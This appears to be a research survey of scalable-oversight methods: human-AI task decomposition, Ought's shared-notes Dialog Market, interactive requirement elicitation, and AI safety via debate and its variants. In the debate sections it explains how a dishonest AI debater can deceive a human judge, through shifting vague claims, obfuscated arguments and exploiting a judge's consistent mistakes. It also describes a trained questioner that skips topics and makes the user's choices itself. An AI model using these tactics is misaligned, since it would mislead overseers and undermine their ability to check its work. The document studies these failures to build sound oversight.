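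The most direct evidence on control comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), in which people worked on questions that a model had divided. Google's Gemini split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. A human rater could edit those answers, and also supplied the missing ones and reviewed the final response. The study covered 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and used the most common answer among three raters.

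With help, raters' accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But their accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The share of all questions on which people could have corrected Gemini therefore dropped from about 13% to about 8%. The share of unsafe plans that raters judged correctly also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9%. However, accuracy on a test about bias and fairness improved by more than 30 points.

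Raters probably corrected fewer of Gemini's mistakes partly because it left them little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. The comparison was observational, so something other than Gemini's help may explain part of the drop in corrections. The raters could still overrule Gemini at any point, and a different judgement would have changed the result.

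| Trial | Who chose the split | Who answered the pieces | Who judged the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A fixed program | The model in training | Nobody |
| Ought, film reviews | People who had read the review | The same people | Other people, one step at a time |
| Wu and colleagues | A fixed algorithm | A model | People, during training |
| Meyerson and colleagues | The researchers | A model | Nobody; repeated answers were votes |
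| Zhang and colleagues | A model | Models | Nobody |
| Shi and colleagues | A model | Mostly a model, with people filling gaps | People |

None of these trials produced a large gain in capability while having people judge the pieces of each answer. The book trial came closest, but its raters helped train the model and did not check the summaries it later produced. Ought's judges checked every step, but only for arguments about a single page of text.

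### Why some tasks resisted splitting

In the Towers of Hanoi, a model can choose the next move if it knows the strategy, the previous move and where the disks are now. Each addition in the adding task needs only two numbers. Language tasks often can't be split into steps that need so little context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's "hand". The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Ought's judges had the same trouble with a claim that a film was about high-school activists. The judges saw quotes with the words "kids" and "brats", while the evidence that the activists were older was scattered through the review.

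Splitting a text into parts can lose evidence that is spread thinly across it. A novel may build up love or resentment through dozens of details, each too minor for a chapter summary. In one review, Ebert made his approval of a film clear through a long description of the heroine's bad luck, although he said little about the film's quality in any single sentence. Mystery novels pose a different problem, because the summary of an early chapter may leave out a detail that only becomes important once a later chapter explains it.

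Missing evidence was also hard for judges to notice. One false claim in Ought's trial was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both sounded relevant, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Ought examined nine false claims that had been accepted under one version of the method and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. The second expert could not point out such gaps, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals.

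Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations and using larger trees with simpler steps. Simpler steps should reduce mistakes within each piece, but they can also remove more of the context a reader needs. Wu and colleagues thought a model might learn better places to divide a book than their fixed algorithm. They doubted this would solve everything, because wherever the cuts fall, a theme spread lightly across a whole novel may not look important in any of the pieces.

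## Dialogue on shared notes with paid human helpers

A worker in a one-pass tree gets one answer to each sub-question and must use it as it stands. If the answer leaves out something she needs, she can only ask a new question of someone who starts from scratch. In dialogue, which is also a form of decomposition, people still make small contributions with a limited view, but they keep changing a shared set of notes instead of each returning one final answer, and later messages can correct or clarify earlier ones. The human overseer becomes one of these contributors.

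### Going back to an earlier answer

Ought describes two additions to the tree that make this possible, one of which is the follow-up message. Suppose a worker asks for the size of a football field and gets 4,351 square metres, the area of an American football field. She can then send "What about a soccer field?" to the same workspace and get 7,140 square metres. She doesn't have to explain that she wants an area, because the workspace still holds the first exchange. She can also return to an earlier version of the workspace and take the exchange in a different direction.

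Reading time slows dialogue, as it slows a chain of workers, because a follow-up usually goes to someone new, who has to read the whole exchange before replying.

The other addition is the persistent workspace, which stays open after someone has replied. It can start with the answer "I don't know", and each worker who sees it makes a small improvement or passes. When an answer changes, the system marks the workspace that relied on it as stale, meaning someone needs to look at it again. A workspace also becomes stale when someone rewrites the sub-question it answers.

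In the adding task, repairing a wrong addition on the lowest level would then take ten additions, the faulty one and one in each of the nine workspaces above it. Starting again would take 1,023. Persistent workspaces also help with the faulty split that counts the 512th number twice. A later worker can start the second half at the 513th number instead, and the correction passes down one branch and back up.

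Someone still has to notice a mistake before it can be fixed, and each worker sees only one workspace, so a program has to choose which one to show next. Ought thought that looping through all the workspaces might be good enough in theory, but in the adding task one loop takes 1,023 visits, nearly all to workspaces with nothing to fix. Ought also had no settled way to divide a budget among workspaces that never close. It did not settle how well repeated improvement protects against human error, since an edit can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

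Talking to a real user is harder than talking to another workspace, because workers can't take back a message, and two workers who wrote to her at once would interfere with each other. Ought therefore treats each message as a new question about what to say next, given the conversation so far. The workers then revise only the notes that her latest reply affects.

### The notes behind a conversation

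Ought had already planned a service around this kind of conversation, the Dialog Market, in 2017. The user sees only a phone chat with what looks like one well-informed partner. The workspace behind the chat is an outline in ordinary language that lists facts about her, points for and against various options, and questions to ask later. Human helpers edit the outline through a website, possibly after signing a confidentiality agreement, and programmers can write bots that edit it too.

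Ought's *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, by its founder Andreas Stuhlmüller, calls each of these steps a "cognitive action". An action can add, change, move or delete a note, or it can be WAIT. A model learns to predict the next one:

next action = f(workspace)

The system carries out the action, then predicts the next one from the changed workspace. After WAIT, it does nothing until someone changes the notes. If the user wants a better job, a helper might add a reminder to find out whether she dislikes her field or only her employer. Another helper might rewrite the reminder as a question and put the user's name in front, which sends it to her as a message. Her reply appears underneath. She never sees most of the other actions.

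Earlier dialogue systems learned to produce the next sentence directly from the transcript. But a doctor may compare several diagnoses and look up a drug between two sentences, and the transcript contains none of that. Learning single actions gives the model an example of every step. It also lets the model leave a question in the notes and wait for a person when it can't do a step, instead of having to reply anyway. The drawback was that there were many recorded conversations but no recorded workspaces. The market was supposed to produce them, because every edit a helper was paid for would also be a training example.

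Stuhlmüller expected direct learning to become intractable as soon as a conversation needed real reasoning, but language models now hold such conversations after training mostly on ordinary text. His point about human help has held up better. A person can correct one line in a set of notes without redoing the whole reply.

In *Generalized Task Markets for Human and Machine Computation*, Shahaf and Horvitz had already described a market that would assign each part of a task to a person or a program based on skill, availability and price. They tested parts of a prototype for translation.

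### Paying for an edit

In a Dialog Market, users pledge money towards their questions, and the market divides it among the people and bots that helped. Working out who helped is difficult. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* gives the hypothetical example of someone who offers $100 for improvements to a Wikipedia page and finds 500 edits a month later. Some changed a single character, some were major revisions, and some undid earlier edits. Judging each one carefully could cost more than the edits are worth.

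One solution is to judge only a random sample. The market evaluates each edit in depth with probability ε. If the evaluators decide that the edit was worth r, the market pays r/ε, and it pays nothing for edits that nobody evaluates. On average, every helper gets the right amount:

ε × (r/ε) + (1 − ε) × 0 = r

This makes the pay for each edit depend on chance, and most people would rather have steady pay. Ought therefore proposed paying helpers the exact value of the edits that people evaluate and a model's estimate of the value of the rest. The model could use the helper's record, other people's votes and the content of the edit.

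Here is an example with invented numbers. A user pledges $100 for help with finding a better job, and her conversation attracts 200 edits. Judging one edit in depth takes $5 worth of someone's time, so judging them all would cost $1,000. If the pledge also has to pay for evaluation, judging 5% of the edits uses about $50 and leaves an average of 25 cents for each edit. Three of the 200 might look like this:

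| Edit (invented) | True value | Lottery prize, at a 5% chance | Model's prediction | Average pay using predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether she dislikes her field or only her employer | $4.00 | $80.00 | $1.20 | $1.34 |
| Merges two duplicate notes | $0.20 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Adds a long list of jobs she isn't qualified for | $0.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 | $0.95 |

The lottery is fair on average, but a single $80 prize exceeds what is left of this user's pledge, so the market would have to pool money from many conversations. Paying helpers the predicted value of their edits is steadier, but it underpays the best edit and rewards the useless one. A standard statistical correction would remove this bias. The market would pay everyone the prediction and, whenever people evaluated an edit, add the evaluated value minus the prediction, divided by ε. But a helper whose useless list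 was evaluated would then owe $19.

The evaluation can itself be a dialogue, which begins with the question "How much should we pay for this contribution?" and has its own notes, helpers, bots and rewards. Evaluators can say which edits helped most, or how much worse off the user would have been without this contribution, instead of naming a price straight away. A statistical model can then work out a price from several such answers.

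These dialogues also contain edits that need evaluating. If each dialogue has 20 edits and the market evaluates 5% of them, every evaluation leads on average to one more, and the expected cost has no limit. If the market evaluates only 1% of them, four evaluations lead to about one more in total. The scheme is affordable only if evaluations are short or rare, and if they are rare, more of the payments depend on the predictor.

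### When the payment is wrong

Helpers will adapt to whatever the predictor rewards. Ought's example is a website where long comments tend to get the best ratings. Once the site pays for length, people write long, bad comments, and length no longer indicates a good comment. Ought hoped that better learning methods would keep up with such changes, and suggested also paying people whose votes turn out to predict careful evaluations.

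Some edits make no sense on their own. A deletion, for example, may be vandalism or the first step of a rewrite. Ought suggested that helpers group related edits and explain them, which makes the edits easier to evaluate but adds work to contributions that may be worth only a few cents.

The closest test of the prediction step came from a separate project, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), which collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. Participants estimated how likely it was that a numerical comparison or a politician's statement was true. They gave a first answer within 15 or 30 seconds and a final one after up to four or eight minutes. The project then tested algorithms on predicting the final answers, much as a market would use cheap votes to predict expensive evaluations.

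The algorithms did only a little better than a constant guess of 50%. With most of the slow answers hidden from training, the best squared error was 0.112 on the comparisons and 0.127 on the political statements, against 0.138 and 0.137 for the constant guess. One of the most successful methods ignored the question's text and the person's identity and relied on other people's answers to the same question. Such a method would have no data on a new edit that nobody has voted on. Evans and colleagues attributed the weak results to their data, partly because people's slow answers were not much better than their fast ones, so the results are little evidence of what better data or current models could achieve. The participants also had no reason to fool the predictor, whereas paid helpers would.

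Even a buyer who reads an edit carefully may reward a seller for leaving out context. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a buyer who gives an event a 10% chance. One piece of information raises her estimate to 40%. A second piece puts the first in context and lowers it to 20%. If she pays for whatever seems useful when she reads it, a seller who knows both pieces earns more by withholding the second.

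Their remedy resembles Ought's evaluation by dialogue. An AI system inspects the information for the buyer, and before deciding what to buy, it can buy further information about what it is inspecting, and so on to a fixed depth. What it learns at the deeper levels has to remain available for the final decision. Suppose someone choosing dinner reads that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and a check on the first warning shows that boiling removes the toxins. If the system uses that fact only to assess the warning, she eats rice. If it also uses the fact in the final decision, she boils the legumes, which is the best choice. This is a good argument for shared notes, because in a one-pass tree the worker who checked the warning might never pass the fact on.

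Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that, for a perfectly rational buyer, this procedure does at least as well on average as any other in which her decisions depend only on information she has bought. They also built a working server but reported no trial with people. For training AI systems, they proposed a different rule, which rewards each contribution according to its effect on the final decision. They point out a flaw in this rule, which is that nobody will make a true claim if a misleading objection to it is easy to make and hard to answer.

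### What Ought built instead

Ought never launched a Dialog Market, and no published experiment has tested the whole scheme. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018), which announced a grant of $525,000, mentions some early prototyping and testing but no running market. By July 2018, Ought had built two programs for recursive question-answering and the website that collected the data for Evans and colleagues (Ought, 2018). None of these systems paid helpers for edits. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a platform for open-ended questions as still only a plan. The organisation later turned to forecasting tools and then to an AI research assistant.

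Ought tested shared notes with unpaid participants in its relay programming trial, where each person worked for ten minutes and left notes and code for the next. According to a second progress report by Ought (2018), 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, of which they solved four. This is weak evidence against shared notes, because the average puzzle got only about 70 minutes of work and some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone.

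The reasons for failure are more informative. Participants introduced bugs that their successors inherited, and people working with strangers could not be sure the earlier code was sound. Using part of a turn to restate the problem, tidy the notes or write tests seemed to help. This work would be hard to price in a market, because its value only appears during someone else's turn.

In a series of one-hour trials with question trees, a group needed at least one or two hours to answer reading questions that take one person five to ten minutes. Ought had planned for a human manager to assign the work, but this proved harder than expected, and a program took over.

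### Questioning a model

Conversation between one person and one model has been tested more directly. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, one group answered 100 exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. The other group answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Participants could ask the model anything.

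| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Participants got better answers by questioning the assistant in ways that exposed its mistakes. Some asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Others asked for a quotation they could find in the story. On the exam questions, they often asked whether each option was true or false, clearing the assistant's memory in between to see whether it would contradict itself. They cleared it twice per question on average. The assistant tended to go along with a participant's misunderstandings, and a fresh conversation removed that influence. Shared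 notes make this check harder because every contributor sees what earlier ones concluded.

The model still misled people. With its help, average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When the group was as confident as the scale allowed, its answer was right only 81% of the time. The results probably overstate what people could do on truly uncertain questions, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. The researchers also excluded the best unaided performer from each group of five. Current models do far better on such tests without help, so the experiment is now mainly useful for the tactics it recorded.

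### Choosing from a list

People may find it easier to choose between options than to think of the right question. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested this with people who want a website but can't describe it in professional terms. Their system turns a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of design topics. At each end point of the tree, the user picks or ranks a few options, or says she doesn't care or doesn't know. The system adds her preference to a running summary and revises the rest of the tree before asking about the next topic. Finally, it writes a full requirements document.

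To measure success, the researchers wrote 37 target documents modelled on real websites and counted how many of each target's requirements appeared in the resulting document. They compared the tree with an ordinary chat and with coding tools that wrote the document without asking any questions.

| Share of requirements met | No questions | Ordinary chat | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
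| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Compared with asking no questions, the tree improved Gemini's score by 19%, GPT-5's by 39% and Claude's by less than 4%. The 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues emphasise is Gemini's gain over ordinary chat, which made Gemini's documents worse than asking no questions did. Conversation alone therefore did not guarantee better oversight, and how the system asked its questions mattered a great deal.

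Almost all the "users" were a language model playing a non-expert. It gave the same answer as human annotators about 68% of the time, close to the 72% agreement among the annotators. One hired person also worked through ten cases, and the documents again improved as she answered more questions. However, the simulated users and the hired person worked from a target document, so the experiment measured how well the questions drew out a fixed intention. It could not show whether the options would change the mind of someone with only a vague idea of what she wanted.

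One of the real conversations suggests that they might. The request was for a tool to monitor website speed, and the system labelled some options as recommended. The person accepted the recommendation on two out of three questions. Part of the resulting document left out two ways of using the tool that the target included, through other software and by typed commands. Someone choosing from a list can reject the options on it but may not realise that others are missing.

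An early mistake can also spread, because each answer affects which questions come next. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system could settle on the wrong objective this way, and advise against using it where safety is critical. Persistent workspaces would let a user revisit an early choice, but only if she could tell that it had caused the problem.

### Less for people to do

Ought intended humans to do a shrinking share of the work in a Dialog Market. The first version could run entirely on human helpers, and bots would take over each kind of edit as they became good enough to earn the reward. Payments would also become more automatic, since every in-depth evaluation helps to train the predictor. Bots could take part in the evaluations as well. The user's replies would still affect the result, but the judgement of human helpers might affect it only through the behaviour that models had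 learned from them.

A similar change appeared in a second experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to ask better questions. In one version, the only reward signal was a penalty each time the simulated user answered "don't care". The share of requirements met rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, but fell in two of the three parts of the document that the training had not covered. Adding rewards that compared the model's work with the target document raised the overall share to 0.559.

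The model also learned to ask fewer questions. Zhou and colleagues count this as efficiency, which is reasonable when the user has no preference. But a model can also avoid "don't care" answers by skipping topics the user would have cared about if someone had explained them, and it then makes those choices itself.

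## Debate with a human judge

A mistake in shared notes can go unnoticed until somebody happens to look at it. In debate, two AI models compete before a human overseer, who acts as judge, and a model earns its reward by finding the mistake and showing it to her. She doesn't have to work out how to split the question, because the models choose what to argue about.

### The rules

In the protocol Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks the winner, and one agent gains exactly what the other loses. The agents choose their own answers, so both can give the same one if they expect it to win. An agent can say that the question is too hard to answer, but it must defend that claim like any other.

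"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two agents, A and B, debate where the judge should go on holiday. A suggests Alaska and B suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. A points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might change her mind after every statement, so the debate should continue, even if she feels sure, until one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change her mind.

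Neither agent in this debate mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A complete case would be a tree containing every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply. If a debate had ten statements and three options for each, there would be 59,049 possible debates, and the judge would read only one. That one can be enough because each agent picks the statement that helps it most. If a better objection to Bali existed, A would have used it. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess a single move in the board game Go can still count the score at the end. The result is evidence about which player opened better, and the evidence is stronger when the players are more skilled.

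The judge also has to follow rules that would be odd in ordinary conversation. Harth explains that an agent that changes the subject when challenged should lose at once, and that whoever wins the disputed sub-question should win the whole debate. If A had answered the suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", A would have lost, because Bali was enough to show that Alaska wasn't the best choice. Without these rules, an agent could make ten weak arguments and abandon each one as it failed.

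### Ten halvings and one addition

In the adding task, a debate can start from the AI system's own total for the 1,024 numbers. A states this total and a sum for each half of the list. If B disputes the total, it can object that the two sums don't add up to it, in which case H checks that addition and the debate ends. Or B can dispute the sum of one half, and A must then defend that sum by giving a sum for each of the two quarters in that half.

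The disputed part of the list shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and so on. After nine choices only two numbers remain, and at the tenth step H adds them. A wrong total must contain a wrong addition, and B can follow the error to it. If the total is right, A can give the true sum wherever B points, and B loses. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below some large number.

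H checks one addition, whereas the tree of workers needed 1,023. She accepts the other 1,022 unchecked because B had every reason to object to a wrong one. Her occasional slips also do less damage, because the result depends on only one of her additions. If she is right 99.9% of the time, so is a debate between two competent agents, while the whole tree is right only about 36% of the time. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, because an agent that knows H always misreads a certain digit can steer the debate towards it.

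The same narrowing can work outside arithmetic. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one model writing a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that a different version is installed. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the program.

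### What a limited judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out how much debate could add. They replaced the judge with a procedure, H, that answers a question, q, with yes or no in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the length of q. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all".

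| Statements | When the answer is yes | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | Questions she can answer herself (the class P) |
| One | ∃x: H(q, x) | Questions whose answers she can check (NP) |
| Two | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) | Questions where she can check an answer against any objection |
| As many as the question needs | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | Everything in PSPACE |

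The holiday question needs only two statements if the judge can compare any two destinations. The best destination is one she prefers to every other, so A names a destination and B names one she would like better, if it exists.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the work takes exponentially long. Perfect play in a game with a limited number of moves is an example. The result doesn't mean that a model trained by debate could solve all these problems. It means that the judge's limits need not be what holds the model back. The proof depends on several assumptions:

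- The judge has limited time but never makes a mistake within it, and she applies the rules exactly.
- The debaters have unlimited computing power.
- Both debaters play perfectly, so B always finds a winning reply if there is one.
- Evidence that an agent reveals is genuine. Two agents can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss that nobody will ever see.

Real judges and models fall short on the first three. Most later work on the theory of debate has tried to avoid assuming unlimited computing power, because that assumption hides the largest problem.

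### Questioning a copy of the debater

A dishonest agent can be evasive in ordinary language in ways that it can't in arithmetic. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that people held at OpenAI in 2019 about physics puzzles. A dishonest debater could make a vague claim early on and later give it whichever meaning helped defend the point under attack.

Their remedy was cross-examination. When an agent makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the agent, which the opponent can question later, quoting its answers to the judge. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't tailor its answers. This is easy to do with language models, because developers only have to rerun the model without the later messages.

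Suppose that A gives sums for "the first half" and "the second half" of the list and counts the 512th number in both. A can then defend whichever sum B attacks by saying that the number belongs in that half. With cross-examination, B asks one copy of A where the first half ends and another where the second half begins. Their answers either fix the boundary, which exposes the wrong sum, or contradict each other, which B can show to the judge.

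In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. A can commit to a solution too long for anyone to read in full, and B can question separate copies of A about different parts of it. The proof again assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Twenty-three bits

Cross-examination can also make the judge's part of a debate extremely short. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, for the honest side always to be able to win.

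They treat a task as a circuit of logic gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. Agent A writes down the output of every gate. B then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate B chose, then A's value for that gate and for its two inputs, and checks whether they fit. For a circuit with s gates, this gives

bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

It takes about 20 bits to pick out one gate among a million, so the judge reads about 23 bits in total. If the task doubles in size, she reads one more bit. No method can do much better in general, because the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits to settle a question whose answer depends on all n bits of its input. The paper also proves that debates in which the judge reads only a logarithmic number of bits can settle every problem that efficient debates can settle.

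Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as strong theoretical support for debate as a way to save human time. But the number of bits is a poor measure of human work. Of the 23 bits, 20 only give the location to check, and the other three are easy to check because everyone knows the rule for each gate. In a contract dispute, the last question might be whether a clause is fair. The answer is a single bit, but a lawyer might need an afternoon to reach it. Nobody has a circuit that computes that judgement, and the paper lists questions about human values among its open problems.

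Debate also saves work only for the judge. A still writes down a million values, and B still has to find the wrong one. In a circuit, B can find it by checking every gate, but in other kinds of argument B may have no practical way to find the error.

### When nobody can find the mistake

An obfuscated argument is a long argument containing an error that neither side can find with reasonable effort. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running more debates between people.

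Prime numbers provide a simple example. Suppose a huge number is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and finding them may be far beyond both agents. A nevertheless claims that the number is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some point X and none above it. B knows that one of these claims must be false but not which, since knowing would be a step towards finding the factors. Whichever range B picks, A splits it again. If B guesses at random, it will almost certainly pick a range with no factor at some step, and A's remaining claims will then be true.

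A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe that is harder to recognise. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest agent picks some related statement S that is about as likely to be true as false. It then makes two claims:

1. S is true.
2. If S is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two claims is false: the second if S is true, the first if S is false. An opponent that can't tell whether S is true doesn't know which to attack. The agent then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement. After ten rounds it has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, so a claim picked at random has less than a 0.1% chance of being false.

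The adding task also has a single error among about a thousand steps, but B can find it by adding the numbers itself. The recipe works because the agent chooses statements that its opponent can't settle. Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

The judge has no good rule for such cases. If she accepts any argument in which B can't point to a flaw, A can win with an obfuscated argument. If she rejects any long argument that B says is probably flawed somewhere, B can defeat sound arguments by expressing doubt. The two situations look almost the same to her. In both, A says that the argument is very likely sound, B says that it contains an error but can't say where, and nearly every step she checks is correct.

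Knowing the answer doesn't help the honest agent much if it can't show the judge why the answer is right. An expert may know from long experience that an approach to a physics problem is wrong, but be unable to break the reason into steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a judge could use debate to check arguments far too large for the debaters to search through. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough for the debaters to search through, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

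### Writing the whole argument out

The first reply was to stop splitting claims during the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In this protocol, A has to write out its entire argument in advance, in steps that a person could judge. B points to a step that it thinks is wrong, and people judge only that step. A can't hide an error behind claims that nobody can settle, because B can predict how people would judge each step.

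For an argument of T steps, the honest agent's work grows only slightly faster than T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. This guarantee is much stronger than the original, which allowed the honest agent unlimited work as well.

The protocol can also handle questions on which people disagree. In one example, model A reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. A also has to predict what share of people would agree that the study has this flaw, say three quarters. If B disputes the prediction, the question goes to human raters, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to what it predicted.

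When a process involves chance, a dishonest agent could choose a sequence of outcomes that are each plausible but almost never occur together. The 2023 protocol prevents this by having both agents contribute to each random draw. Each names a number between 0 and 1, and the system adds the two and drops any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.75 give 0.37. An event that A has given a 30% chance happens only if the result is below 0.3, so it doesn't happen on this draw. As long as one agent picks its number at random and neither sees the other's choice first, neither can control the result.

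A number of human judgements that doesn't grow can still be very large. For disputed steps where people disagree, the published protocol asks for

192 × (150K)² × log 100

ratings, where K describes how strongly a change in people's answers can change the conclusion. Even when K is 1, this comes to about 20 million ratings of one step. A version of the proof that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants, and the formula is designed to make the proof work rather than to be economical. Still, a practical version would probably have to rely on a far rougher estimate of what people think.

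The writing is a larger burden. In the programming example, the author would have to document why every part of the code works before the reviewer had objected to anything. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long for any model to produce. Debaters then have to use the short version to choose which parts of the long one to explore, and obfuscated arguments become possible again.

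### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, returns to splitting claims but no longer requires the second agent to find the error. One agent, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a little if the estimator tends to agree with it.
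2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest figure is too high, too low or about right. It also offers a few subclaims that would settle the matter.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new figure for the original claim.
4. The prover gains if the figure has moved in the direction it predicted and loses if it has moved the other way. The estimator gains or loses the opposite amount.
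5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new figure.

If the estimator gave a claim a probability of 90% and its figures for the subclaims imply only 60%, a prover that had said "too high" gains 0.3 on average. The system multiplies this gain by a weight that increases with each round, so a contradiction exposed late in the debate outweighs earlier losses.

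To see what happens to an obfuscated argument, suppose that the prover offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. The prover has to pick one and bet on the direction of the error. If it says "too low" and the next round reveals the truth, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time:

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

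Betting on "too high" also averages zero. A prover that doesn't know where its own error is therefore gains nothing from hiding it.

An honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and has what the paper calls a stable argument is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Here d is the depth of the argument and ρ measures its stability. If the prover answers correctly only a fraction c of the time, some estimator can limit its average reward to about c/ρ^(d+1), using only moderately more computation than the prover. Against such an estimator, a prover that often answers incorrectly receives less than an honest one with a stable argument.

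### What counts as a stable argument

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts produce only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies favour the drug. At least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, so ρ is 4. If a proof has 40 necessary steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the proof is wrong could be as high as 40%, so ρ is 40.

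Instability would make the protocol inefficient for the adding task. The total is right only if both halves are right, so each split has a ρ of 2, and after ten splits the factors multiply to 1,024. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in the same way, so the protocol would save little work compared with checking every addition. The halving debate is much better here because B can find the error itself.

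When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject them even if they are correct. The 2025 paper presents this as erring on the side of safety, since the estimator can still defeat false arguments, stable or not. But the protocol doesn't solve the judge's original problem of telling a true but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, because it can reject both. The paper suggests that developers could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and save the protocol for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

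The proof also leaves the difficult task of finding a good enough estimator to training. It shows that one exists by describing how to build it, but the method uses the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The bound on the resources the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for any particular verdict.

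An early version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. This is a small example of several experts missing a flaw in an argument that looked sound.

### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

All these protocols work only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

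"AI safety via debate" first tested the method with a simple program as the judge. The program had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest agent and a liar named different digits and took turns revealing pixels, six in total. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest agent won 74.4% of the time, which supports the idea behind cross-examination that a liar is weaker after committing to an answer.

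The agents couldn't fake a pixel, which favoured honesty, but some lies still worked well, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. These lies were hard to refute partly because the rules limited what the honest agent could show. The agents could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so the honest one couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have had a line. Ought's film-review trial had the same problem, because rebuttals had to be quotes.

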